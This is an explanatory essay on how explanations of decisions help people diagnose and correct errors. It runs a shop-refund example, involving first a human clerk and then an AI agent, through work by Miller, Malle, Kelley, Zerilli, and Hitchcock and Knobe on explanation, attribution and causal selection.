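# Explanations that let others diagnose and correct an agent's decisions

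## What does it mean for an explanation to help someone put things right?

An explanation of a decision is an answer to why the decision came out as it did. People want explanations out of curiosity, to learn, or to settle who is to blame, and often because the decision looks wrong and somebody has to put it right. Philosophers and psychologists have long written about explanation, and computer scientists took it up once they were building systems that make decisions. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) cite MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a substantial explanation component. The field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of its effort goes into helping people understand or trust a system. Helping them correct one is a narrower aim and requires something more specific, as a small dispute in a shop shows.

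On 10 April a customer brings goods back and asks for her money. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. In the shop's record the delivery date is 1 March, 40 days ago, so the clerk refuses. In fact the goods arrived on 21 March, 20 days ago, and the shop owes her a refund. The manager, who has to deal with the complaint, asks the clerk why he refused. He could answer in at least three ways:

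- "I follow the policy."
- "The return window had closed."
- "The record gives 1 March as the delivery date."

None of these is a lie. The second needs a little charity, since the window was still open, but the clerk believed that it had closed and refused on that ground, so it is true as an account of why he refused. What separates the answers is what the manager can do next. The first would have been just as true if he had paid out, because he followed the policy with every customer that day. The second narrows things down to the deadline. Yet "closed" is a conclusion, which the clerk reached from a limit, a date and some counting, and any of those could be off. She would have to ask again. The third gives her a single item that she can compare with something else, say the courier's slip, and the comparison exposes the mistake. (It helps only because there is a slip. A manager with no other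 evidence of the delivery date would learn from the same answer where to look, and no more.)

The clerk in this story is the **agent**, whoever or whatever made the decision. The manager is the **corrector**, the person who uses an explanation to find and fix what went wrong. The false date is the **fault**, the condition that has to change for the decision to come out right. Whether a decision is right depends on a standard, which here is the shop's 30-day rule. A manager who thought 30 days was too short would place the fault in the policy, and the clerk's third answer would not help her much.

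### An AI agent at the counter

Suppose the shop replaces the clerk with an AI agent, a system built on a language model that reads the order record, applies written instructions and grants or refuses refunds. The date is still false, and the same correction still fixes the problem. "I follow the policy" is still useless to the manager. Her expectations may not change much either. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey that drew on more than 250 social science publications, discusses an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This argument is about people's expectations, and it leaves open whether the agent works in those terms. Whether agents report their reasons truthfully is a separate question, and the evidence on it comes later.

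A false record is only one possible source of a wrong decision. The clerk read the screen correctly and reasoned correctly from it, so nothing about him needed fixing. An AI agent in his place might have a bad instruction, such as one to count the 30 days from dispatch, or a habit picked up in training, such as refusing whenever a customer sounds angry. An agent with that habit could refuse even with the right date in front of it.

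*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a paper on the failures of AI agents, separates these possibilities by scoring whether the agent correctly answers factual questions about its situation, called probes, and whether it then takes a correct action. An agent that answers "21 March" and refuses anyway has answered correctly but acted wrongly. According to the paper, this shows that the failure lies in how the agent decided only if the probes cover everything the decision requires, meaning that at least one action is correct across all situations that share those answers. Suppose the shop also requires a receipt, and two customers have the same delivery date but only one has kept her receipt. Questions about the date have the same correct answers in both cases, but the correct actions differ. A wrong refusal might then come from misreading the receipt, which the probes did not cover.

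### Reasons, causes and interventions

A **reason** is a belief, desire or value in the light of which an agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes reasons that favour an action, reasons that motivate the agent, and reasons that explain the action without doing either. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing favoured the killing, but his belief makes it intelligible. Many philosophers would say that the reason is what he believed about Desdemona, not his state of believing it. The content is what matters to a corrector, because she can check it. Like Othello, the clerk acted on something false, and he had no better ground for refusing. Suppose that someone in the warehouse typed the wrong date. The slip helps to explain the refusal, but it was never the clerk's reason, and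 he cannot cite it because he doesn't know about it. So an honest and complete list of an agent's reasons can still leave out the event that produced the fault.

The most familiar test of causation uses a **counterfactual**, a statement of what would have happened if some factor had been different. On the account that Miller traces through Hume and Lewis, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* starts from an idea closer to what someone correcting a decision does: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E.

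A barometer's reading and the coming of a storm go together because both depend on atmospheric pressure, but moving the needle by hand does not bring on a storm. Suppose the shop's computer prints a "late" sticker based on the delivery date the clerk uses, but the clerk never looks at stickers. Stickers and refusals will go together every time, yet peeling off a sticker will change nothing. Changing a factor "in the right way" means making an **intervention**, a change from outside that leaves alone everything the factor does not affect. The encyclopedia's entry calls such a change "surgical", meaning that any effect must come through that factor alone. A drug trial fails this condition when patients recover because somebody has treated them and the drug itself does nothing. Likewise, if the manager corrects the date and then stands beside the clerk while he reconsiders, he may pay because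 she is there. A developer who corrects the date and also adds "check carefully" to an AI agent's instructions has changed two things, and cannot tell which one led to a refund.

The refund rule is simple enough to write out:

pay if (date of request − recorded delivery date) ≤ 30 days

With a recorded date of 1 March, the difference is 40 days and the clerk refuses the return. If only the recorded date changes, to 21 March, the difference is 20 days and he pays. He also pays if the false date stays and the limit is raised to 45 days. By this test, both the date and the limit are causes of the refusal. Only the date is the fault, because raising the limit would leave the record false and let through returns that the shop means to refuse. So a cause of the refusal is not necessarily the thing to fix. People habitually pick one cause out of many, and Leake, a computer scientist, has proposed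 criteria for picking the one that suits a repair. The report covers both subjects later.

### Why this rather than that

Miller's most directly useful finding for someone correcting an agent's decisions is that "why?" questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they often leave the alternative unsaid. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may ask why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why she didn't let Michael open it. "Because she was hot" answers the first question, but it would be a poor answer to someone who wondered why she hadn't turned on the air conditioning, since being hot explains that equally well.

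Lipton gives a more serious example, a famine in India. Someone who asks why the famine happened this year and not in earlier years may be told that there was a drought. Someone who asks why it happened in India and not in another country may need a different answer, that India had not built up reserves. Both answers are true, but a government would respond differently to each.

The manager's question has foils too. If she means "why did you refuse rather than pay?", the date is the answer. Having heard the customer protest that the goods came three weeks ago, she might instead mean "why did you refuse rather than call me?" The date doesn't explain that. The reason may be that nobody told the clerk to refer disputed dates to a manager, which is a second fault and needs a different remedy. As *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) notes, the foil a listener has in mind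 may differ from the one the explanation addresses, and stating the foil openly removes the doubt.

Miller distinguishes a foil from a counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with it. The foil is an alternative outcome (the clerk pays), while the counterfactual used to test a cause is a case in which that cause is absent or different (the record has 21 March). A good contrastive answer connects the two by naming something that differs between the actual case and the case in which the foil would have happened. "I follow the policy" is a poor answer because it is true in both cases.

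Van Bouwel and Weber, as Miller reports, hold that some why-questions have no foil. People ask these about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, and the answer calls for an unbroken causal chain. Van Bouwel and Weber associate contrastive questions, which do have a foil, with unexpected events. Their view seems fair for questions in general, but it matters little for someone correcting an agent, because she asks when a decision has surprised her and usually has in mind the decision she thinks the agent should have made. Miller adds that naming a foil is useful in practice because it shows which part of the matter the person does not understand. If she names none, it does not help to default to the decision's negation, such as "rather than not refusing", because on Lipton's argument a full answer would have to list every cause.

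His other main findings are that people select one or two causes and seldom want all of them, that citing causes explains better than citing probabilities, and that explanation is social, because explainers adapt it to what they think the listener already believes.

Explanations of an AI system's decisions can also confuse two questions that Martens and colleagues separate, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about the system and the second is about the world, but even data scientists trained in causal inference have trouble keeping them apart. If our customer asks why the shop refused her a refund, there is a good answer. There is no good answer to why she isn't entitled to one, because she is. If she asks why she was refused and the agent tells her why she isn't entitled to a refund, it will defend its mistake as though it were a fact about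 her.

### Justifying, excusing and persuading

People often answer "why?" with something other than an explanation. A justification, in the sense Miller adopts, gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the agent reached it. "Thirty days is generous, and we treat everyone alike" justifies the clerk's refusal without mentioning the date.

Austin (1956), in *A Plea for Excuses*, distinguishes justifications from excuses. In a justification, we accept responsibility for what we did but deny that it was bad. In an excuse, we admit that it was bad but don't accept full responsibility, or any. If you dropped the tea-tray, "Yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, and "yes, but there was a wasp" is an excuse. Austin grants that the two can come very close, and Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, remarks that it has proven difficult to agree on how they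 differ.

An excuse is often more useful than a justification to someone trying to correct a decision. When the clerk says "I can only go by what's on the screen", he is protecting himself, but he is also telling the manager that the fault may lie in what the screen shows. Other excuses, such as "it was a very busy day", may clear the clerk without locating the fault. The manager therefore has to judge what she hears by what it lets her check, whatever the clerk hoped to gain by saying it.

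Someone trying to correct a decision needs a **faithful explanation**, one that names what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible. Miller observes that explainer and listener can have different goals, and that when an AI system's explanations are meant to generate trust, a less likely explanation that convinces might in some cases be better than the true cause. That may hold for someone who only needs reassurance, but a person who relies on such an explanation to correct the decision will fix the wrong thing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit refusal explained by "employment stability" when the model doesn't use that factor. An applicant who believed the explanation might stay in a dull job for another year and be refused again.

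The explanation "I follow the policy" was faithful, but faithfulness alone is not enough to help someone put things right. An explanation can be true, persuasive, or useful for making a correction, and having one of these qualities doesn't guarantee the others.

### Repair and prevention

The manager now changes the date to 21 March and pays. This is **repair**, which corrects the present case. **Prevention** stops the same failure from happening again, and for that she needs to know how 1 March got into the record. Someone may have mistyped it, or the computer may be copying the dispatch date into the delivery field, in which case every customer with a slow parcel is losing some of their 30 days.

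Quality managers have long made this distinction. A glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a correction as action to eliminate a detected nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and a corrective action as action to eliminate its cause. A third term, preventive action, covers problems that have not happened yet. In the wording of the standard ISO 9000:2015, as reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, preventive action prevents occurrence, while corrective action prevents recurrence. Prevention as defined above is what the standard calls corrective action, because it starts from a failure somebody has already noticed.

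Repairing an error and preventing similar ones can require different explanations. "The record gives 1 March as the delivery date" tells the manager all she needs to repair the error, but to prevent others she has to investigate further. Martens and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of five purposes for AI explanations. One purpose is to reveal erroneous reasoning in a particular case so that someone can correct it, and another is to improve the model or the way its makers train it. The other three are to win acceptance for a system, to justify its individual decisions, and to help everyone involved learn over the long term. An explanation could serve those three purposes without helping anyone correct the false date.

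### Who does the correcting

So far the corrector has been a manager with the authority to edit the record. Others who want to correct a decision have different powers, and an explanation that helps one may be useless to another. When an AI agent is at the counter, four kinds of corrector matter.

The **user** works with the agent and relies on its output, like a sales assistant who asks it whether to pay and can overrule it or give it better information. The **person affected** is the customer, who cannot change the system. She can contest the decision or look for **recourse**, a change she could make herself to get a different decision, such as sending in the courier's slip. The **operator** is the business that deploys the agent, here the shop, and it controls the records, the instructions and the policy. The **developer** built the model or the agent and can retrain or redesign it.

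The grouping is close to one by Langer and colleagues, whose categories include developers, users, deployers and affected parties. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) relates those categories to the legal definitions in the European Union's AI Act. Other papers use different names. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, uses "operator" for whoever gives a system its inputs and receives its outputs, which in the shop would be the sales assistant. It also stresses that one person can hold several roles. For example, a customer who argues with the agent in a chat window is both its user and the person affected. Regulators are a further audience. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists their need as auditing for legal and ethical compliance, though the operator or developer will normally make the changes an audit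 calls for.

These people do not always want each other to be well informed. In the loan case that Tomsett and colleagues discuss, an applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender fears that an applicant who understands the system too well could game it. Similarly, a shop might hesitate to tell customers that a courier's slip overrides its records, since slips are easy to forge. The developer may have nothing to fix. If the agent read 1 March, applied the 30-day rule and refused, retraining it would waste money, and the most useful explanation for the developer would show that.

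## What do a person's reasons reveal that others can correct?

In his most useful answer, "The record gives 1 March as the delivery date", the clerk told the manager what he believed and where the belief came from. People also explain behaviour by pointing to moods, habits, orders, upbringing or character, and these explanations differ in what they let others correct. Psychologists have studied them since the 1950s as part of **attribution theory**, which concerns how people decide what caused someone's behaviour. Fritz Heider, who founded the field, thought that ordinary people do this much as scientists do, and Hilton (1991) remarks that this analogy dominated later research.

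### Three tests for where a cause lies

Suppose the manager doesn't ask the clerk anything and tries to work out from the outside why he refused. The psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people in her position look for whatever varies along with the behaviour. They use three tests:

- **Consensus:** do other people do the same? Any clerk who saw that record would have refused, so consensus is high.
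- **Distinctiveness:** does this person act differently in other cases? The clerk pays most customers, so distinctiveness is high.
- **Consistency:** does he do the same whenever this case comes up? If the customer came back tomorrow he would refuse her again, so consistency is high.

In Kelley's model, when all three are high, the cause is whatever the person is responding to, here this particular return. If other clerks would have paid and this one refuses nearly everybody, day after day, the cause is something about him. If he refused this return once but would accept it on most days, the cause is a passing circumstance, such as a long queue.

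In *The How and What of Why*, McArthur (1972) tested Kelley's model on Yale undergraduates, who read about sixteen events, such as a man laughing at a comedian. For each event, 64 students also learned whether consensus, distinctiveness and consistency were high or low, while another 23 read only the events. When the information fit the pattern that Kelley ties to the person, 86% of answers pointed to the person, compared with 24% among students without the information. When all three were high, 61% pointed to the thing the person was responding to, compared with 18%. So people can reason as Kelley described, though McArthur admits that her method could not show whether they would look for the information themselves.

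Consensus had the least influence on whether students attributed the behavior to the person. It accounted for about 6% of the variance, compared with 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency. This works against the clerk, because the evidence that clears him is that any colleague would have refused on the same record.

Kelley's tests correctly point the manager to the return rather than the clerk, but "something about this return" could mean its price, its packaging, the customer or the date. The psychologists Lalljee and Abelson objected in 1983 that people usually want a more specific explanation. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, illustrates their objection with John, who dislikes a film that most viewers love. The tests attribute his dislike to something about John, but don't identify what. A friend who had invited him would want to know what he disliked about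 the film, to avoid choosing another like it.

In another of Leake's examples, John leaves his bicycle unlocked. Most people want to protect their bicycles, but John may have wanted to get rid of his, or he may have forgotten to lock it. The explanation "something about John" covers both possibilities, but a reminder would help only if he forgot.

### Reasons and what lies behind them

Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, compare two explanations of why a woman yelled at someone: because he broke the window, and because it was so hot outside. Attribution theory classifies both as "situation" explanations. The psychologist Bertram Malle separates them, because the woman had the broken window in mind when she yelled, while the heat only affected her. If somebody else broke the window, telling her so should stop the yelling, but nothing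 anyone could tell her about the weather would stop it.

In Malle's theory, the first question is whether the behaviour was intentional. In "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well", the wish is Anne's reason for something she chose to do. In "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well", the same wish is only a cause, since she didn't choose to be nervous. If the clerk meant to press "pay" but hit "refuse", he had no reason for refusing, and the manager should move the buttons further apart.

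For intentional actions, people mostly cite reasons. These may be beliefs, desires or valuings, which are likes and dislikes such as "he can't stand being shouted at". According to Malle and colleagues, anyone who gives a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it, and also that the action followed from it by ordinary practical logic. The clerk's refusal fits the pattern:

1. He wanted to apply the shop's 30-day rule.
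2. He believed that the goods had arrived 40 days earlier.
3. Therefore he decided to refuse.

The logic makes reasons useful to someone trying to correct a decision. If the refusal followed from the two premises and one is false, replacing the false premise should change the decision. The manager doesn't need to know anything else about how the clerk's mind works.

Other explanations describe what led to an agent's reasons, which Malle calls the **causal history** of those reasons. Someone might say that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy, or because her whole family is apolitical, but Kim did not reason from either of these. A causal history can include upbringing, culture, unconscious motives, hot weather, and things the agent failed to think of. One of Malle's examples is "She doesn't realize that every vote counts", which can't have been Kim's reason because it describes something missing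 from her thinking.

**Enabling factors**, the remaining part of Malle's scheme, explain how an agent managed to do what she had decided to do. They include skill, equipment and opportunity. "A neighbour drove her to the polling station" explains how Kim managed to vote, but not why she wanted to.

### Whom to ask

Malle and colleagues asked 139 students to recall the last time they tried to explain their own behaviour and the last time they tried to explain someone else's. For intentional actions, students gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 items of causal history per explanation when explaining themselves, compared with 0.70 and 1.14 when explaining others. They also cited more beliefs for themselves than for others (0.90 against 0.32) and somewhat fewer desires (0.56 against 0.74). Malle and colleagues caution that causal histories were unusually common in this study, so the size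 of the differences may not be typical, but differences in the same direction appeared in five further studies.

Agents know what they were considering, while observers have to guess. An observer can often infer a desire from the situation, since most people who join a queue want what is at the end of it. Beliefs are harder to guess because they depend on what the person saw and heard. A manager who wants to find a false belief should therefore start by asking the clerk. A colleague who watched him is more likely to offer background, such as "nobody ever trained us on disputed dates", which may be what she needs to prevent similar mistakes.

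She should not be too impressed by a long list of reasons, though, because reasons make an agent look thoughtful and in control. In the sixth study, observers who were trying to manage an audience's impression gave 1.81 reasons per action, compared with 1.04 for similar observers who were not. Agents can also be sincerely wrong about why they acted.

Agents also tend to leave out "I thought" when they explain their actions. Someone who has turned on a sprinkler will say that the plants were dry, while an observer is more likely to say that she *thought* they were dry. One of the clerk's answers to the manager, "The return window had closed", leaves out "I thought" in the same way. A manager who takes this answer as a fact about the calendar has no obvious next question, but if she reads it as "You thought that the return window had closed", she can ask what that belief was based on.

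### Matching the correction to the explanation

Correcting a false belief takes information. The manager shows the clerk the courier's slip, and if he really does want to apply the rule, he pays. This corrects the decision, but the next clerk to open the record will form the same false belief, so the manager has to correct the record as well.

Information does little to change an unwanted goal. Suppose the clerk refused the refund because the shop pays him a bonus for keeping refunds low. The slip removes his excuse, but he still wants the bonus and may find another reason to refuse. The manager has to argue with him, give him a new instruction or abolish the bonus. Valuings are even harder to change. She probably can't talk him out of disliking customers who shout, but she can tell him to call a colleague when one does.

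Problems in the causal history of a person's reasons often call for training or better conditions. A clerk at the end of a double shift needs a new rota, and one who still slips back into a 14-day rule he learned in his last job needs practice. But if a clerk didn't call the manager because he never knew he should refer disputed dates, she only needs to tell him, even though his ignorance was part of the causal history and not one of his reasons. Malle's categories sort explanations by their role in the agent's thinking, so they suggest a type of correction but don't guarantee that it is the right one.

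When the reason is an enabling factor, the corrector changes the agent's access. Perhaps the till accepts a refusal without a second signature. Requiring one would change what the clerk can do by himself without changing his beliefs or wishes. Agents can also fail to do something because they lack the means. A clerk who wanted to check the date with the courier but had no login needs a login rather than advice to be more diligent.

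### "He is careless"

The manager might have skipped all this and concluded that the clerk is careless. People do give this kind of explanation. When McArthur gave her students no further information about four everyday mishaps, such as "George translates the sentence incorrectly," 35 answers attributed the mishap to the person and three to what he or she was responding to. Over all sixteen events, the students favored the person only slightly, 24% to 18%.

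However, her students had to choose from a short list, and "something about the person" can include what he believed. When Malle and colleagues let people explain behaviour in their own words, they rarely cited character traits, giving 0.27 such explanations per behaviour compared with 1.70 of other kinds. So the habit may be weaker than is commonly thought, but it still matters here because an irritated manager can easily fall into it.

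A trait belongs to the causal history. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. She may have reasoned that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him, but she certainly didn't reason from "I am a tyrant". Similarly, carelessness was not a premise of the clerk's that the manager could replace. Calling the clerk careless also doesn't identify the mistake. A careless clerk might misread the date, miscount the days or forget the limit, and each mistake needs a different remedy. Telling the clerk to be more careful would not have saved the customer's refund, because even the most careful clerk would have read 1 March.

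"He is careless" is useful when it sums up a pattern. Under Kelley's tests, the pattern would be that other clerks handle the same returns correctly, while this one makes mistakes with many kinds of return and keeps making them. A manager who finds this pattern should recheck his earlier refusals and have someone countersign the new ones. The description doesn't identify the cause, so in the meantime she still needs to find out whether he needs glasses, training or a different job.

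### The scheme with an AI agent at the counter

The AI agent that replaces the clerk can fail at points that roughly match Malle's categories. The shop can also change one thing and run the same request again, several times if the agent's answers vary. It couldn't do this with the clerk, who would remember the first attempt.

| What led to the wrong refusal | Nearest part of Malle's scheme | Correction | Test that isolates it |
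|---|---|---|---|
| The record has a false delivery date | False belief | Correct the record | Change only the date |
| An instruction sets a weekly ceiling on refunds | Unwanted goal | Rewrite the instruction | Remove only that line |
| Training left a habit of refusing angry customers | Causal history | Retrain the model, or send these cases to a person | Put the same request in calm words |
| The agent cannot open the courier's tracking page | Missing enabling factor | Give it access | Add only the access |

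Instructions can fall under more than one heading. A ceiling on refunds works like a goal, while "count the 30 days from dispatch" works more like a false belief about what the rule is. The shop can correct either one by rewriting the instruction.

Some corrections also last longer than others. A clerk who has once seen a courier's slip overrule the record will probably think of it again. If a customer tells the AI agent in a chat that the date is wrong, it may pay her, but its next conversation will normally start from the old record and instructions unless the shop has given it a memory. Telling the agent about an error therefore usually fixes only the case at hand, and to prevent the error from recurring, someone has to change what every later conversation starts from. If the error comes from a habit learned in training, the shop may be unable to do this, since the developer has to retrain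 the agent. The shop can still keep the agent away from cases in which the habit does harm.

### Does an AI agent have beliefs to correct?

The table uses words such as "belief" and "goal" from human psychology. *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) defends using such words for the decisions of AI systems, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do: working from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it is a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls the third the **intentional stance**. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess computer's move by supposing that it knows the rules and the position of the pieces and wants to win than by calculating the flow of electrons or reading its code, which hardly anyone does. One can then rank the legal moves from best to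 worst and expect one near the top.

Zerilli argues that something in a machine, or in the pattern of its behaviour, can play the part that beliefs play when we interpret a person, though he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs. He thinks an explanation in these terms is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided that it also lets people predict what the system will do. He argues partly from parity. A machine that takes over a human official's job should normally meet the same standard as the official, and we do not ask officials for a complete account of their brains. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that moved most of its members, which would tell them more than brain scans would.

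His best example for someone trying to correct a system is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The explanation "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is short and lets us predict which pictures the system will get wrong. It also shows that the classification was unjustified and suggests a remedy, which is to train the system on more pictures of wolves on grass.

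But Zerilli's argument is about judging a decision, which is a different task from correcting the system that made it. He accepts that fixing a malfunction may require a deep understanding of the system, and that people who want to control or improve a system look for explanations at the level of its design. Even for judging, he does not insist that an explanation mention beliefs. He wants it to be brief and to predict well, and he allows that it may do both without mentioning them.

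An explanation that predicts a model's outputs may not show others how to correct the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that simplified explanations made after the fact are not fully faithful to the model they describe. Zerilli disputes her objection, but one of his own cases shows why faithfulness matters for correction. A model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and an explanation cites race, which the model does not use. Zerilli concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it valuable so long as it predicts the scores. It could alert an auditor to an injustice, but an engineer who tried to delete the race variable would not find one.

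Zerilli also assumes good faith. The systems he discusses are trained on labelled examples to produce a score or a category, and he holds that they are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. That assumption doesn't automatically extend to an agent built on a language model, which can write a fluent account of its own reasons. The account may be unfaithful even if the agent has nothing like an intention to deceive.

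An AI agent's reasons may also be less useful than the clerk's for correcting a decision. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tests whether an agent reads the date correctly and refuses anyway. If so, correcting its "belief" about the date would not correct the refusal.

If the critics are right, the shop can no longer assume that its AI agent considered the date and reasoned from it. It also can't clearly separate the agent's reasons from their causal history, because that distinction depends on what the agent was aware of. Most of the table still applies, since the record, the instructions, the training and the tools exist whether or not the agent has a mind, and someone can change each of them and see what happens. The developer can also still run Kelley's tests by giving the same request to other models, giving this model other requests, and repeating the original request tomorrow.

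Descriptions of an agent's beliefs and goals can then still serve as a source of hypotheses. "It believes that the goods arrived on 1 March" implies that the agent will pay if only the date in the record is changed, to 21 March. If it does pay, the manager knows how to correct the decision, whatever happened inside the agent. "It believes that angry customers are not entitled to refunds" implies that saying the opposite in the instructions will fix the problem. If the developer adds that statement and the agent keeps refusing, the description suggested the wrong fix, and she will have to deal with the habit itself.

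## Why do people call one thing the cause when many contributed?

A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, yet people say that the spark caused the fire and regard the oxygen as a condition. Calling one contributing factor "the cause" and treating the rest as background is **causal selection**. People do it with decisions too. The clerk's refusal depended on the false date, the limit and the customer's coming in on 10 April. She would have got her money if she had come in March, but hardly anyone would say that the shop refused her because she came on 10 April.

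People who explain an event have to select from its causes. Miller mentions a story about a fatal car accident that takes only a few paragraphs to tell but has a causal chain of more than 20 events and 30 causes. The selection matters to someone correcting a decision, because she will probably first try to change whatever is named as the cause.

Philosophers have often thought it unimportant which of many contributing causes people single out. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, quote three of them. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no philosophical right to call only one of them the cause. David Lewis had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". Ned Hall thought a complete list of a forest fire's causes must include the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning.

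Hitchcock and Knobe agree with all this about causal structure, meaning the facts about what depends on what. But those facts already let us predict what would happen if we changed any factor, so why do people single one out? They answer that causal structure includes everything we *could* change to get a different outcome, while the causes people name tend to be things we *should* change. For example, a student who failed a test would have passed if she had drunk less the night before. She would also have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both statements may be true, but only the first is worth considering when she thinks about what to change.

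### The professor and the pens

Their main evidence is an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that uses the following story. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. Both groups take them, although the receptionist keeps emailing reminders. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

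Each participant read the story and rated only one statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "Professor Smith caused the problem" averaged 5.2, while "The administrative assistant caused the problem" averaged 2.8. Yet the two acts contributed equally, since there would have been a pen on the desk if either person had left one. People who rated the statement about the assistant tended to reject it even though they weren't asked to choose between the two people, apparently because the story contained a better candidate for the cause.

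Hitchcock and Knobe explain the result through **norms**, which may concern what usually happens, what people ought to do (under morality, the law or an office policy), or how a machine or organ should work. They think people blend all of these into a single impression of how normal an event was.

This impression affects which counterfactuals people consider. When something abnormal happens, people imagine the normal thing in its place, but they seldom imagine something abnormal in place of something normal. In a study by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, Mr Jones dies on his way home when a truck runs a red light. Some participants read that he had left work early that day and that he sometimes took a scenic route. Others read that he had taken the scenic route that day and that he sometimes left early. Asked to complete the sentence "if only…", the first group tended to wish that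 he had left at his regular time, and the second that he had taken his regular route. The first group was much less inclined to wish that he had taken the scenic route, though that would also have kept him away from the truck.

These counterfactuals then affect the causal judgment. People imagine Smith obeying the rule, see that a pen would have remained, and call him the cause. They may never imagine the assistant leaving her pen alone, because nothing she did prompts them to consider an alternative. *Causal judgment in the wild* gives a similar account of why people say that lightning, rather than oxygen, caused a fire. In the cases people might imagine, lightning and fire usually occur together, but oxygen is often present without fire.

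### Why the abnormal factor might be the one to change

None of this shows that people are good at choosing which cause to name, but Hitchcock and Knobe argue that they generally are, and give a separate reason for each kind of norm.

Suppose a journal's reviewer rejects a paper because he believes nobody should use "and" more than three times on a page. A different reviewer would have saved the paper, and so would using hardly any "ands". Only changing the reviewer is likely to help with the next paper, because most reviewers don't share his view. So correcting a statistically unusual factor tends to work in other cases as well.

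With moral norms, the concern is what a change does besides fixing the problem. The department could keep a pen on the desk by stopping the professor from taking pens he shouldn't, or by making the assistant go without. Both would work, but the second would be unfair to the assistant.

Their example for norms of proper functioning is a factory where Lauren, not Jane, is responsible for oiling the machines. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could have oiled it, but then she might have neglected her own work, and the two would have to check with each other every day from then on. Getting Lauren to do her job is simpler. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave "Lauren caused the machine to break down" an average of 3.34 and the same statement about Jane an average of 0.37.

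Norms are especially useful when the cause is a failure to act. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) discusses Billy, a sick boy whom no doctor treats. Any doctor could have treated him, but if one was assigned to him, it makes sense to name that doctor and leave out the others. Likewise, neither the clerk nor anyone else in the shop called the manager about the disputed date. Without some idea of whose job it was to call, the manager would have to count all of them as causes.

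Hitchcock and Knobe distinguish what the concept of a cause is good for from the criteria by which people apply it. They do not claim that "cause" means "the best thing to change"; astrophysics, for example, deals with causes that nobody could ever alter. People respond to abnormal factors that made a difference, and this usually leads them to something worth changing. But a person who applied the criteria perfectly could still miss the best intervention, as Hitchcock and Knobe accept, just as a smoke alarm, which warns of fires by responding to smoke, can be set off by burnt toast. Nor do they claim that the criteria evolved to help people find things worth changing.

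### Is it only blame?

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues instead that people want to blame whoever broke the rule, and exaggerate that person's part in the outcome to justify the blame. His theory and the counterfactual one predict the same ratings for the pen story, so testing one against the other requires different cases.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested two such cases in a study with 3,422 participants. In the first, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs properly, the doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, yet participants rated the doctor's decision as its cause at 3.9 and the pharmacist's at 2.5. Even the doctor's rating was just below the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants didn't quite agree that the doctor's decision was the cause. In the second case,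 a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The red wire was rated 4.9 and the black wire 2.7. Philosophers in the sample showed the same pattern.

Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, studied causal judgments about events that involved no people. Their 275 participants watched videos in which two balls collided and one rolled towards a goal, while a paddle either moved or stayed put. Before each video they learned a rule, for example that the balls should not collide. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what *would* cause it to get there. They chose a factor more often when it broke the rule, although there was nobody to blame and the outcome had not yet happened. Breaking the rule raised the odds of choosing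 a factor about fourteenfold in one video and less than threefold in another. A later experiment in the series suggested that this variation came from a preference for the most recent event, which Miller also lists among people's habits of selection.

So blame cannot be the whole explanation, but it does seem to be part of it. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a music festival where Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. Some participants read that the festival had banned smoking. Others read that Mark had broken a dress code by coming in his underwear, or that he had failed to wear a green cap for a world record attempt. A last group read about no rule.

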